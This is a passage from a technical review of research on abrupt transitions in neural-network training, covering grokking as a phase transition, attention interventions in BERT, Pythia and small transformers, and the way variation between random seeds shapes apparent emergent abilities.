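Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of narrowing in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained transformers on addition modulo p, using p as the measure of size and keeping the network and training method fixed. The control parameter was the share of the addition table used for training. They trained 50 networks with different seeds at each setting, first for 13 primes from 53 to 251 and then, near the threshold, for six primes from 149 to 397.

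Their order parameter measures how concentrated the network's internal activity is. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the variation along the five strongest directions to the variation along all the others. Its final value rose with the share of the table used for training, and the rise became steeper as p grew.

They then applied two stricter tests. The first uses the *Binder cumulant*, a number that describes the shape of the distribution of results across seeds. At a true transition, its curves for different sizes should cross near the same value of the control parameter. The curves crossed at a training share of about 0.39 in the first set of runs and about 0.42 in the second, and the spread of the crossings shrank from 0.057 to 0.019.

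The other test measures how much the results vary between seeds. The peak of this variation should keep growing with size near a true transition but level off in a crossover. A curve that keeps growing fitted the peaks better than one that levels off, by 16.8 points on the *Akaike information criterion*, a standard score for comparing fitted formulas. Differences above 10 usually count as strong evidence.

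This is good evidence against a simple crossover, but it has some limits. The second set has only six sizes, and across both sets the largest p is less than eight times the smallest. Bi and colleagues compared the growing curve with only one formula that levels off, and the variation could still level off at a larger p. They also stopped every run by step 40,000, so a network that would have generalized later counted as one that hadn't. Part of the threshold may therefore reflect how long they trained.

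It is unclear from these results which kind of transition it is. At the two largest primes, the Binder cumulant became negative, which hints at a first-order transition. But the results of the 50 runs formed a single cluster, with no sign of coexisting phases. All these measurements describe the state at the end of training, so they don't show how abruptly any single network changed.

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to testing training time. Across 350 runs with different values of p, it reports that the average accuracy curves line up after the epochs are rescaled by an amount that depends on p. Under its assumptions, the width of the transition shrinks as a power of p. But this width reflects how much the timing of the transition varies between runs. The average curve could become steeper because the runs generalize at more similar times, even if the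 transition within each run takes as long as before. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the relative width in each run separately.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) uses the same methods from physics to test whether the wait before grokking grows without limit as weight decay approaches a critical value from above. It compares networks with 0.82, 19 and 85 million weights, but at only three values of weight decay, which it calls too few for a full analysis of how the transition changes with size.

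*Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) studies bursts in the gradients, which it calls avalanches, and how the size of the largest one grows with the number of hidden neurons. It calls grokking a phase transition, but the quantity it tracks changes continuously during training.

*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) finds a similar pattern in transformers and in networks without attention. Because the wait before grokking varies by orders of magnitude with network size, it measures time relative to the epoch at which each network groks:

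t = (epoch − g)/g

where g is that epoch. This is the right scale for testing whether transitions narrow, since a change that keeps the same relative width takes up the same range of t at every size. The paper uses it to compare avalanches before and after grokking, and its main result concerns how their size grows, which is a separate question from whether the transition itself gets narrower.

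## Interventions on the internal structure behind a jump

The tests from physics measure how sharp a transition is, but they can't identify the part of the network that produces it. Researchers look for that part by changing pieces of the network and checking whether the behaviour changes too.

### Why matching curves are not enough

Suppose an attention head starts to focus on useful words at step 20,000, and the network's grammar improves at step 25,000. The head may have caused the improvement. But both changes could result from a third, such as better internal representations of the words, or the head's new pattern could be a by-product that the network never uses. The training curves would look the same in all three cases.

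If researchers stop the head from forming and the network's grammar still improves on schedule, the improvement didn't depend on the head. If they make the head form earlier and the grammar also improves earlier, that is good evidence that the head helps.

Researchers can intervene during training or on a saved checkpoint. On a checkpoint, they can switch off an attention head (*ablation*) or replace its output with values from another checkpoint (*patching*). These tests need little compute, but their results can be misleading. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* describes a small transformer that had to match an image with one of two labelled examples and copy the label. Switching off the strongest of its eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and switching off any other single head barely changed it. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy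 with the other seven switched off. Because the heads duplicate one another's work, a researcher who removed them one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

The way researchers switch off a head also affects the result. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two methods in a network that copies text. One sets the head's output to zero before the layer mixes the heads together. The other sets values to zero after the mixing, when they no longer belong to a single head. The two methods' rankings of the heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057) and had no head in common in their top fives. With the correct method, zeroing before the mixing, five heads had larger effects than randomly chosen heads, but the evidence that they were specific to the copying task was weak.

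Even a correct ablation shows only what a finished network depends on. Chen and colleagues point out that a component may form early, lose its purpose and still be so entangled with the rest that removing it damages the network. Conversely, a network may need a component only while it is learning. Researchers have to intervene during training to test either possibility.

### Suppressing grammatical attention in BERT

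Chen and colleagues ran such a test on BERT, in which some attention heads come to focus on grammatically linked words, such as a noun and its verb, during the steep drop in the loss. They measured how often the word a head attends to most is the grammatically linked one. This score jumped at the start of the drop. Scores on BLiMP, a test of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, rose abruptly a little later.

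The attention pattern appears before the grammatical skill, which suggests that the pattern makes the skill possible. A comparison of 25 fully trained BERT networks with different seeds does not support this, because the networks with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar. But the pattern could still play a causal role if the skill needs only a certain amount of grammatical attention and every network has more than that.

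Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to

loss + λ × (sum of attention between grammatically linked words)

For each linked pair of words, the sum includes the highest attention weight that any head gives to the pair in each direction. A positive λ penalizes grammatical attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. The team tested each network on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after some further training.

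| Training | Loss on masked words | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Grammatical attention rewarded | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Grammatical attention penalized | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither the attention pattern nor the grammar score showed a clear jump. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar, but their results support a weaker claim. Random guessing scores 0.5 on BLiMP, so the penalized networks kept about 70% of the ordinary networks' advantage over guessing. The 0.07 difference between the two groups' scores is about twice its standard error. They also note that the penalized networks eventually found other ways to represent some of the grammar.

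Rewarding the attention pattern had no effect on the final grammar score and made the loss much worse, so more grammatical attention than usual doesn't help. The timing results are better evidence that the pattern plays a causal role. When the team lifted the penalty at different steps, the pattern appeared at different times, and the jump in the grammar score always came after it.

The penalty may also have affected more than grammar. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and nearby words no longer received most of the attention in the penalized networks, so some of the damage could come from losing local context. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have changed a closely related structure instead of the one they targeted.

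The effect of the penalty depended on when it ended. Networks penalized for only 3,000 steps developed the grammatical pattern earlier and more strongly than ordinary networks, though their small advantage in loss faded with longer training. Networks penalized for much longer never showed the jump in grammatical attention. The worst time to lift the penalty was around step 6,000, when the penalized networks were starting to rely on a different strategy that used more distant words. This suggests that the network's state before the jump affects whether and when the jump happens.

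Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used both kinds of intervention on left-to-right language models. These models' predictions of how long people take to read each word get better early in training and then worse. The turning point roughly coincides with the formation of induction heads and grammatical heads. If these heads were directly responsible for the decline, switching them off should improve the predictions. Switching off the induction heads in a Pythia model with 70 million weights did improve them on one set of reading times, but the results were mixed across models and datasets. When they instead used a penalty to suppress the heads during training, the later decline was smaller. They conclude that the heads change what the model learns afterwards, which an ablation of a single checkpoint would miss.

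### Changing the attention map of a small transformer

In the pair-sum task, the correct attention map is known in advance, so Gopalani and Hu could change it directly. The copied first number needs one input and each of the fifteen sums needs two, so the correct map has 31 entries. Their *attention progress measure* is

progress = (total size of the 31 correct entries) / (total size of all entries)

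The measure ignores the sign of each entry because the network uses *linear attention*, which can give negative weights. Most transformers use *softmax attention*, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A network that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score below 0.1 on this measure.

Within the first steps of training, the network showed two signs of poor internal organization: it tended to output the same number repeatedly, and its internal representations of different output positions were nearly identical. Both began to fade before the loss dropped, as the measure rose during the plateau between steps 50 and 150.

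Gopalani and Hu then multiplied the correct entries by a constant c during training, leaving out the entry for the copied number. If the correct entries have 8% of the total attention, c = 10 raises their share to 47% and c = 0.2 lowers it to below 2%. With c = 10 from the first step, the network learned the task sooner and the internal representations never became as similar. Starting at step 25, 50 or 75 also sped up learning. With c = 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted much longer.

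This shows that the length of the plateau depends on the attention map. But multiplying the correct entries also strengthens the signal that reaches the rest of the network, so the experiment doesn't show how much the natural rise between steps 50 and 150 contributed to the jump.

In another experiment, the team froze parts of a fully trained network and trained the rest from random weights. The plateau disappeared when they froze both the attention weights and the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token and its position). It remained when they froze only the embeddings or only the *MLP*, the part of the network that processes each position after attention has combined the tokens.

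Gopalani and Hu conclude that attention is the bottleneck. The comparison is a little uneven because the attention weights came with the embeddings they had been trained with, while the MLP did not. The other parts had to learn to produce the kind of inputs this MLP had been trained on, which may be harder than learning the task with a new MLP. The result still rules out the simple alternative that the delay before the jump is mainly the time the MLP takes to learn addition modulo 17.

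### Patching attention maps between Pythia checkpoints

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same bottleneck in ordinary language models, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. The onset varied widely between seeds. For each model, they compared the first checkpoint to predict the correct next token with the checkpoint before, usually 1,000 steps earlier, because that token's probability jumps between the two.

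Their patching test has four steps.

1. Run the later checkpoint on the text and save the attention map of every head.
2. Run the earlier checkpoint on the same text, but give one head its later map. Everything else, including the content that the head copies from each token, stays as it was.
3. Repeat this for each head and rank the heads by how much the patch raises the probability of the correct token.
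4. Patch the top heads together, up to 16 of them.

Baherwani and colleagues found that patching 16 attention heads closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints on several tasks, including repeating a string, continuing a numbered list and choosing the right name in a sentence about two people. Patching fewer heads helped less, so the missing skill depended on several heads at once. In the repetition task, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, whereas both had spread their attention almost evenly at the earlier checkpoint.

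The earlier checkpoint could already use a correct attention map, so most of the other parts of the skill must have been in place before the probability jumped. Those parts had developed with almost no sign in the output, which is evidence of hidden progress.

Patching doesn't show that the attention maps formed suddenly, because it transplants a finished map and would succeed whether that map took 10 steps to form or 900. A useful further test would be to patch in a mixture of the two maps, starting with, say, 10% of the later one, and then increase its share. If the probability of the correct output rose only above a certain share, a map that formed gradually could still produce a sudden jump in skill.

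The choice of heads also leaves some doubt, because the researchers picked the 16 heads that raised the probability most on one text and then measured their combined effect on the same text. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, 16 heads is a third of the total. Patching 16 randomly chosen heads would show how much of the gain comes from simply making the earlier model more like the later one.

Baherwani and colleagues checked whether the same heads recur. In the 410-million-weight model, the top 16 heads for two different repetition texts shared about six on average, several times more than expected by chance. That supports a shared mechanism, but the overlap ranged from two to ten heads across seeds. The probability also jumped at different steps for different texts, even within one task.

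Before ranking the heads, the researchers discarded any whose attention to the first token of the text had increased from every position. Many heads that scored well in the early checkpoints had this pattern, which is common in transformers and has no obvious connection to the task. A high patching score therefore doesn't by itself show that a head performs an understandable step of the skill.

### One jump for each row

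Natural text has no single correct attention map, so Baherwani and colleagues also built a task that has one. The network reads 16 random bits and outputs 16 new ones, each a sparse parity of three particular input bits. A matrix with one row per output bit records which three inputs matter.

The network was a one-layer transformer with eight softmax heads. Its loss alternated between long plateaus and sharp drops, and each drop came from learning a single row. In the highlighted example, two heads attended almost evenly to the inputs at step 2,500 and had focused on the three correct bits for one output by step 3,000. The order in which the network learned the rows differed between seeds.

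As in any sparse parity, finding two of the three correct bits doesn't lower the loss. This explains the plateau before each row, but it also means we can't tell from the loss whether the heads were gradually moving towards the right bits.

With a bonus added to the attention scores at the correct positions, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. On a harder version with eight relevant bits per output, the ordinary network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while the one with the bonus converged in under 1,000.

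They got a similar result on *cellular automata*, where a rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Longer rows made the loss curves more abrupt, although the rule still used only three cells. With 512 cells, the ordinary network made no progress in 10,000 steps. With a bonus on the correct cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

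### Gradual or abrupt attention

Gopalani and Hu found that the attention map improved gradually before the loss fell, while Baherwani and colleagues describe it as changing abruptly, at the same time as the skill. They used different tasks, measures and measurement intervals, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

**The measure.** For the matrix task, Baherwani and colleagues tracked the *entropy* of each head's attention, which is high when the attention is evenly spread and low when it is concentrated. For one output, it is

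entropy = −(sum over the inputs of share × ln(share))

Entropy doesn't depend on whether the attention is on the correct inputs. It also changes little at first as attention shifts to them. The table shows the entropy when a head splits a given share of its attention evenly among the three correct inputs and the rest evenly among the other thirteen.

| Share on the three correct inputs | Entropy |
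|---|---|
| 0.19 (even spread) | 2.77 |
| 0.30 | 2.74 |
| 0.50 | 2.52 |
| 0.70 | 2.15 |
| 0.90 | 1.57 |
| 1.00 | 1.10 |

When the correct share reaches 0.50, it has completed 38% of its rise, but entropy has completed only 15% of its fall. A researcher who plots entropy could therefore miss early progress that Gopalani and Hu's measure would show.

But measuring entropy can't make a slow change look sudden. If the correct share rose at a constant rate, the middle 80% of the fall in entropy would still take about 65% of the time. A sharp fall in entropy therefore means the attention itself changed quickly, at least towards the end.

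Chen and colleagues' BERT results also show that the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. The average attention weight on grammatically linked words, which is close to the share that Gopalani and Hu used, still jumped.

In the Pythia experiments, all of the change happens between two checkpoints, so the experiments can't show whether the attention started to improve before the probability did.

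But spacing doesn't explain everything. Dahiya and Blondin followed one attention head in the 160-million-weight Pythia model that attends to the second mention of a repeated name. The share of its attention on that name was 0.021 at step 1,000, 0.009 at step 2,000, 0.849 at step 3,000 and 0.934 at the end of training. Almost the whole rise took at most 1,000 steps, so its relative width is at most 0.5. The rise in Gopalani and Hu's measure began around step 50 and was still under way at step 150, so its relative width is at least 2. With that relative width, the Pythia head's attention to the name would still have been rising at step 5,000.

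The same head changed more gradually when Dahiya and Blondin measured how strongly it acted on the rest of the network, by projecting its output onto a chosen direction. The projection went from −0.03 at step 2,000 to −1.34 at step 3,000, −4.59 at step 5,000 and −6.22 at the end. By step 3,000, the attention share had reached 91% of its final value, but the projection had reached only 22%. So whether the head formed abruptly depends on whether we mean the words it attends to or its effect on the output. Dahiya and Blondin chose the head because of its role in the finished model, so the results could miss heads that did this job earlier and then stopped.

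A partly correct attention map is almost useless in both synthetic tasks, so the attention could improve for some time without much effect on the loss. In the pair-sum task, for example, the inputs run from 1 to 16, so knowing one of the two numbers rules out only one of the 17 possible answers.

However, each output of the matrix task needs three inputs instead of two. In the toy network from the parity section, multiplying more weights together made the wait longer and the final acceleration sharper, and something similar may happen here. The pair-sum network also used linear attention. Gopalani and Hu chose it because softmax attention can make gradients very small, which other researchers had proposed as a cause of sudden learning. When they repeated the experiment with softmax attention, the plateau was longer.

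The two tasks also differ in how their outputs are related. All fifteen sums use the same rule, so the network can learn them together, whereas the rows of the matrix are unrelated and the network learns them one at a time. The average attention in the pair-sum network could have risen gradually because the attention for each output changed abruptly at a different time, but this is unlikely. Networks that started with the correct map learned the rest quickly, so the loss on each output would probably have dropped soon after its attention was right. The total loss would then have fallen in stages, but it stayed almost flat.

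Some of the disagreement is about what the change in attention is compared with. Gopalani and Hu call the change gradual because it starts before the loss changes in the same run, while Baherwani and colleagues call it abrupt because it takes up a small part of a long run. Both descriptions could apply to one network. To compare the tasks fairly, researchers would have to compute the share of correct attention for each output in the matrix task, at closely spaced steps, and plot it beside that output's loss. This would be easy because they know the matrix.

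In the image-matching experiments, the researchers used *clamping*, which holds some of the network's internal signals at chosen values throughout training, to watch the other parts learn separately. They identified three parts of the induction mechanism that develop smoothly, and they suggest that the interaction between these parts causes the sudden jump in the loss. One of the three copies the label to the output, a step that researchers had often assumed was easy to learn.

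### How general the attention bottleneck is

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, studied a task in which the network can't learn the right attention until its output layer has learned something. The network reads a string of any length and has to say whether it contains a particular symbol, without being told which one. It has one attention head and a linear output layer, and computes

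prediction = (sum over the symbols of output weight × share of attention on that symbol) − 1

The target is +1 if the string contains the symbol and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose all the output weights equal b. The shares of attention add up to 1, so the prediction is b − 1 wherever the attention goes. Changing the attention doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient for the attention weights is zero. Once the output weight for the target symbol is slightly larger than the others, moving attention towards that symbol improves the prediction, and the attention weights can start to learn.

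Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that the network can learn the task in three phases: one step for the output layer, one step for the attention, and then further training of the output layer. They also prove that training only the output layer or only the attention fails for at least one choice of the symbol, as does updating the attention first. The table gives the average test accuracy over 50 seeds with an alphabet of 50 symbols, for this task and for one in which the string must contain two particular symbols.

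| Training order | One symbol | Both of two symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Output layer only | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 0.93 |

When both layers trained together on the one-symbol task, the output weights separated first. The gap between the share of attention on the target symbol and the largest share on any other symbol reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127, a relative width of about 3, so the attention changed late but not abruptly.

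Given these results, calling attention the bottleneck does not explain why it formed slowly. Attention can be the last part to form, and supplying it can end the plateau, even if it was slow only because it lacked a useful signal from the output layer. In the one-symbol task, a correct output layer would help from the start by giving the attention a useful gradient. In Gopalani and Hu's experiment, the correct MLP made little difference. Their task requires the network to combine two numbers, so even a correct MLP may provide little useful gradient while the attention is still spread over many inputs.

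The order that Han and Ghoshdastidar describe fits the patching result in Pythia, where the earlier checkpoint could already use attention maps that it had not yet learned to form. But their proof covers networks with a single layer and a simplified form of attention, so it doesn't explain why patching works in a language model.

Han and Ghoshdastidar's own experiments include exceptions. In the task with two symbols, training the attention alone did about as well as the three-phase schedule. They suggest that with four heads and random output weights, some heads may already have favoured one of the symbols. In another task, which asks whether certain pairs of letters occur an even number of times, the output layer led only briefly, and the attention finished first.

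The order may therefore matter most in small networks with few heads. Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads helped on both of their synthetic tasks, which they attribute to each head searching separately for a useful pattern. They tested only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion weights, and say it is an open question whether attention also limits more complex skills in larger models.

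## Differences between random seeds

In the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues studied, the random seed affected more than the timing of a skill, since some of the smaller models never acquired it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, use this kind of variation to explain sudden gains. (Their first author is not the Zhao whose definition of an ability came up earlier.)

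"Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities" argues that each trained network either has a skill or lacks it, and that the probability of having it changes continuously with network size. A plot with one network per size then jumps wherever one network failed and the next succeeded, even if the chance of success rose only slightly between them. A continuous metric should not remove such a jump, so the paper disagrees with Schaeffer and colleagues, who attribute sudden jumps to discontinuous metrics. It also disagrees with the view that a skill switches on at one particular size, since the size at which a jump appears depends partly on chance.

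### Counting and adding beyond the training length

Zhao and colleagues first trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks. In the counting task, the network reads two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Training sequences had lengths up to 30, and test sequences had length 60. The other task was addition with the digits written in reverse, so that the network produces the ones digit first. Its training lengths went up to 35, and the test length was 40. The team varied model size by changing either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer, and trained 250 networks of each size for counting and 200 for addition.

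At many sizes, the addition networks split into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. As the networks grew, the most common score stayed low and then jumped to the high group's level, while the average rose much more smoothly. Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones score 0%. If the share of successes goes from 45% to 55% between two sizes, the average rises by only 9 points, but the most common result changes from failure to success.

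A researcher who trains one network per size will usually see something close to the most common result, but individual seeds can give very different plots. On the counting task, accuracy jumped with size for seed 93 and rose almost in a straight line for seed 205. The same seed number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each point on such a plot is in effect a new random draw.

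Average accuracy on the counting task also dipped as the team widened four-layer networks, then rose again. Among the networks that scored above 50%, however, the average rose throughout, so the dip came from a temporary fall in the share of networks that succeeded. Wei had cited tasks with a dip as evidence that emergence is more than a matter of rescaling. The dip in the counting task is real too, but it reflects the odds of success more than how well a successful network performs.

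### Scoring the clusters with a continuous metric

Exact match could have created the two groups by itself, so Zhao and colleagues also scored each network by its worst token:

error = average over the test answers of (the largest loss on any token in the answer)

This score is the largest of several continuous quantities, so it is also continuous and has no pass/fail threshold. It is more sensitive to rare mistakes than the average loss. If a network gives one token of a 40-token answer a probability of 0.01 and gets the rest right with near certainty, the average loss is 0.12, but the largest token loss is 4.6.

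The addition networks still formed two clusters under this score, which the readout explanation does not predict. The result for counting is less clear because the failed networks formed a broad hump instead of a tight group. Loss also cannot fall below zero, which compresses the scores of successful networks and can make their cluster look tighter than it is.

As networks grew, the distribution of scores across seeds changed abruptly in one respect. The smallest addition networks all failed, but at two heads or at three layers a cluster of highly successful ones appeared, without scores first spreading out and slowly separating. On the counting task, one-layer networks of every width were nearly perfect at length 30 but failed at length 60. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which the successful cluster appears as the minimum capacity for the skill. It is well below the size at which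 most networks succeed.

It is unclear how abrupt this change is, because layers and heads can only be added one at a time. Going from one head to two doubles the width of the network, and a smaller increase might have shown the second cluster growing out of the first.

### Answer formats and grammar rules

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They set the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training all the weights on news text mixed with MMLU-style questions. They used 80 seeds per condition, although an appendix gives 20 for some of the larger model's runs.

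With 5% exam questions in the mix, most of the smaller models scored near 0% on MMLU. With 10%, they split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The larger model had no failures at 10%.

Random guessing among four options scores 25%, so a model near 0% is not giving valid answers. The two clusters therefore differ mainly in whether the model has relearned the answer format, and some models in the upper cluster may know little about the subjects. This threshold differs from the one in Du and colleagues' checkpoints, where models that had not yet improved scored at chance.

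The clusters also appeared in the loss on the exam questions. To check that they were not an accident of 80 runs, the team used *Hartigan's dip test*, which starts from a curve showing the share of runs below each loss value. If the losses have one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it, while two clusters make it level off in the gap and then rise again. The test measures the largest distance between the observed curve and the closest single-peaked one. For the smaller model at 10%, p was below 0.001, meaning that a single-peaked distribution would very rarely produce a distance this large. The ordinary training loss on the same kind of runs had a single smooth peak, so the split did not extend to everything the models learned.

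The restarted models all shared the lower layers of one pretrained network and were relearning something that network had already learned. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much 80 fresh pretraining runs would differ.

Zhao and colleagues trained networks from scratch to turn English statements into questions. "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb, rather than the main clause's, would produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The question examples in training fitted both rules. When 90% of the other training sentences were chosen to favour the correct rule, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%.

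A score of 0% here means that the network has learned the wrong rule, so describing networks as having or lacking the skill is not quite accurate. The odds of learning the right rule also don't seem to change smoothly, because the average score over 80 seeds jumped from near 0% to 80% when the share of helpful sentences reached 10%.

### Runs caught midway

These experiments compare networks at the end of training. To apply the result to training time, suppose that a skill's onset times are spread evenly over 40,000 steps, and that each network takes 2,000 steps to go from failure to success. If the researchers stop all the runs at the same step, the only networks caught midway are those whose transition began in the last 2,000 steps:

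share caught midway = length of a transition / spread of onsets = 2,000 / 40,000 = 5%

When training stops, 5% of the runs are partway through the transition and the rest have either finished or not started, so a histogram of scores has two clusters with very little between them. Stopping training earlier or later changes the sizes of the clusters but not the 5%, as long as the stopping point falls well inside the spread of transition times across seeds.

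| Spread of onsets (steps) | Length of each transition (steps) | Share caught midway | Expected number among 80 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.4 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 5% | 4 |
| 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 40 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 40 |

The second and fourth rows describe equally fast transitions, but only the second would produce two clear clusters. The clusters show that the transitions are short relative to the spread of onsets. They can't show that a transition is discontinuous, because a change that takes 2,000 steps can still be gradual.

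A histogram across seeds can look to most people like two clusters even if the transitions aren't short relative to the time before them. Suppose the onsets are spread evenly on a logarithmic axis from step 1,000 to step 1,000,000, and each transition lasts as long as the wait before it, as with induction heads. The networks partway through their transition at step T are those that began it between T/2 and T, and they make up ln 2 / ln 1,000, or about 10%, of the total. The other 90% have either not started or already finished.

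We can also estimate how long a transition takes from the share of runs caught midway. If none of 80 runs is midway, the true share is probably below 3.7%, so if onsets are spread over 40,000 steps, a transition takes less than about 1,500 steps. But this estimate requires knowing the spread of onsets, which a histogram of final scores does not show.

It also requires that all the networks are on the same path, with some further along than others. This is doubtful for the addition experiments. Zhao and colleagues trained those networks until they converged on sums of the training lengths, then tested them on longer sums. A network that fails on 40-digit sums can be nearly perfect on its training data, in which case the loss does little to change it. The networks that passed and those that failed might have drifted apart slowly from the start, towards different solutions that fit the training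 data equally well. The gap between them would then not show how fast either group changed. Researchers could check this by plotting the test score of each run over time and by training the failed networks for much longer.

### A race between two circuits

In one experiment, the reason for the split is better understood. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each training sequence followed one of K tables, which give the probability of the next symbol based on the current one.

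A network can predict well by memorizing the K tables and working out which one is in use, or by forming an induction head, which works even for tables it has never seen. Networks memorized the tables when K was below about 94 and formed an induction head when K was larger.

Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks with different seeds at K = 94. Each one either formed the induction head early or had not formed it after 50,000 steps. None formed it late in training, whereas onsets in the earlier calculation were evenly spread.

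Their explanation is a race. In a simplified model, the network's prediction is a weighted mixture of what the two circuits predict:

prediction = θ × (circuit A) + (1 − θ) × (circuit B)

Training raises θ whenever circuit A gives the correct symbol a higher probability than circuit B does. The signal that improves circuit A is proportional to θ, and circuit B's is proportional to 1 − θ. The two signals have equal weight at θ = 0.5, but circuit A's has nine times the weight at θ = 0.9. A small early lead therefore grows, even if the other circuit would have been better in the end.

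Two experiments support this. Slowing the learning of one part of the induction head to a tenth of its normal rate roughly doubled the value of K at the boundary, even though the slowdown didn't change what the network could compute. This suggests that the boundary doesn't depend only on which solution the network can represent. Telling the network which table was in use, which speeds up memorization, raised the value of K at the boundary about tenfold.

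The sharp split between seeds is also compatible with a mechanism that builds up gradually within each successful run. Gibson and colleagues reduced the transformer to eight parameters plus its settings for attention by position, and trained it on an unlimited supply of tables. The two most important quantities, attention to the previous symbol and the strength of the matching step, grew in proportion to training time while the loss was flat. The loss dropped steeply once they were large enough.

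For values of K from the boundary up to an estimated 7,000, networks that have formed the induction head eventually switch to memorizing if training continues. So a histogram made much later could show only one cluster, consisting of networks that memorize.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) found that near such a boundary, even runs with the same seed can end differently. The experiments fine-tuned a transformer with 11,856 weights on arithmetic with remainders. Changing the number of processor threads alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so the rounding errors. In 49 of 300 runs, this changed whether the network generalized, but the overall success rate barely moved because runs flipped in both directions. This suggests that the probability of success is more stable than the outcome of a single run, but estimating it takes many runs. At a true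 rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points with ten seeds, 11 with 80 and 7 with 200.

### Seeds that barely matter

In other experiments, the onset varies little between seeds. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports grokking times for ten training setups with five seeds each. The standard deviation was typically 8% of the average time and at most 18%, in a setup close to the boundary between grokking and not grokking. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also found that the point at which induction heads form varied little across three seeds.

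If the onsets vary little between seeds, the two clusters can disappear. Suppose the onsets average step 10,000 with a standard deviation of 800, and each rise takes 4,900 steps, a relative width of 0.49, as in the modular-addition run. At step 12,500, nearly every network is midway through its rise, and the histogram has a single cluster. The same transitions would form two clusters if the onsets were spread over 100,000 steps. Whether researchers find two clusters therefore depends as much on how widely the onsets vary as on how fast each network changes.

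Ordinary language models seem to vary little between seeds on broad tests. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine training runs to each of five Pythia sizes. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was consistent across seeds, except for two runs of the 410-million-weight model in which the loss had spiked during training. Baherwani and colleagues, however, found widely scattered onset times in the same kinds of runs.

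The results are compatible because a benchmark score averages over many questions, so models with almost the same score can answer many of them differently. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how often models with different seeds gave the same answers, using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5, which corresponds to giving the same answer about 62.5% of the time on four-option questions where chance agreement is 25%.

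The evidence that a network either has a skill or lacks it is strongest for narrow skills near a threshold of size or data, in small models and often on tests outside the training distribution. The largest model in the Pythia runs has 410 million weights, and neither study shows how much seeds matter in models hundreds of times larger.

### Averaging over seeds

Researchers often plot the average of several runs, which widens a transition just as averaging over examples does. Suppose the onsets are spread evenly from step 20,000 to step 60,000 and each network's accuracy climbs in a straight line over 2,000 steps. In a run that starts to climb at step 40,000, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% of its rise in 1,600 steps, a relative width of 0.04. The average over many seeds reaches 10% of its rise at step 25,000 and 90% at step 57,000, a relative width of about 1.3. The average curve mostly shows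 the share of runs that have finished climbing.

With three seeds, the average instead climbs in three steps, each a third of the full height, which a reader might mistake for three stages of learning. A shaded band around the average does not help much, because it can centre on scores that almost no run has. In the example with evenly spread onsets, the median follows the run with the middle onset time, so it stays as steep as a single run but hides how much the runs differ.

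Some papers therefore report more than the average over all seeds. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), the model solves hard equations with some seeds and gets stuck on the easiest kind with others, and the paper gives averages over all seeds and over only the successful ones. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) plots each seed separately because the average made the individual runs look more variable than they were.

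Another remedy is to shift the curves so that each starts when visible learning begins. *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for simulated agents that learn to reach a target. Each agent first goes through a period of random length with no visible progress. The researchers set time zero to the moment when an agent's average attempt first takes fewer than 180 of the 200 steps allowed, which makes later learning easier to compare across agents.

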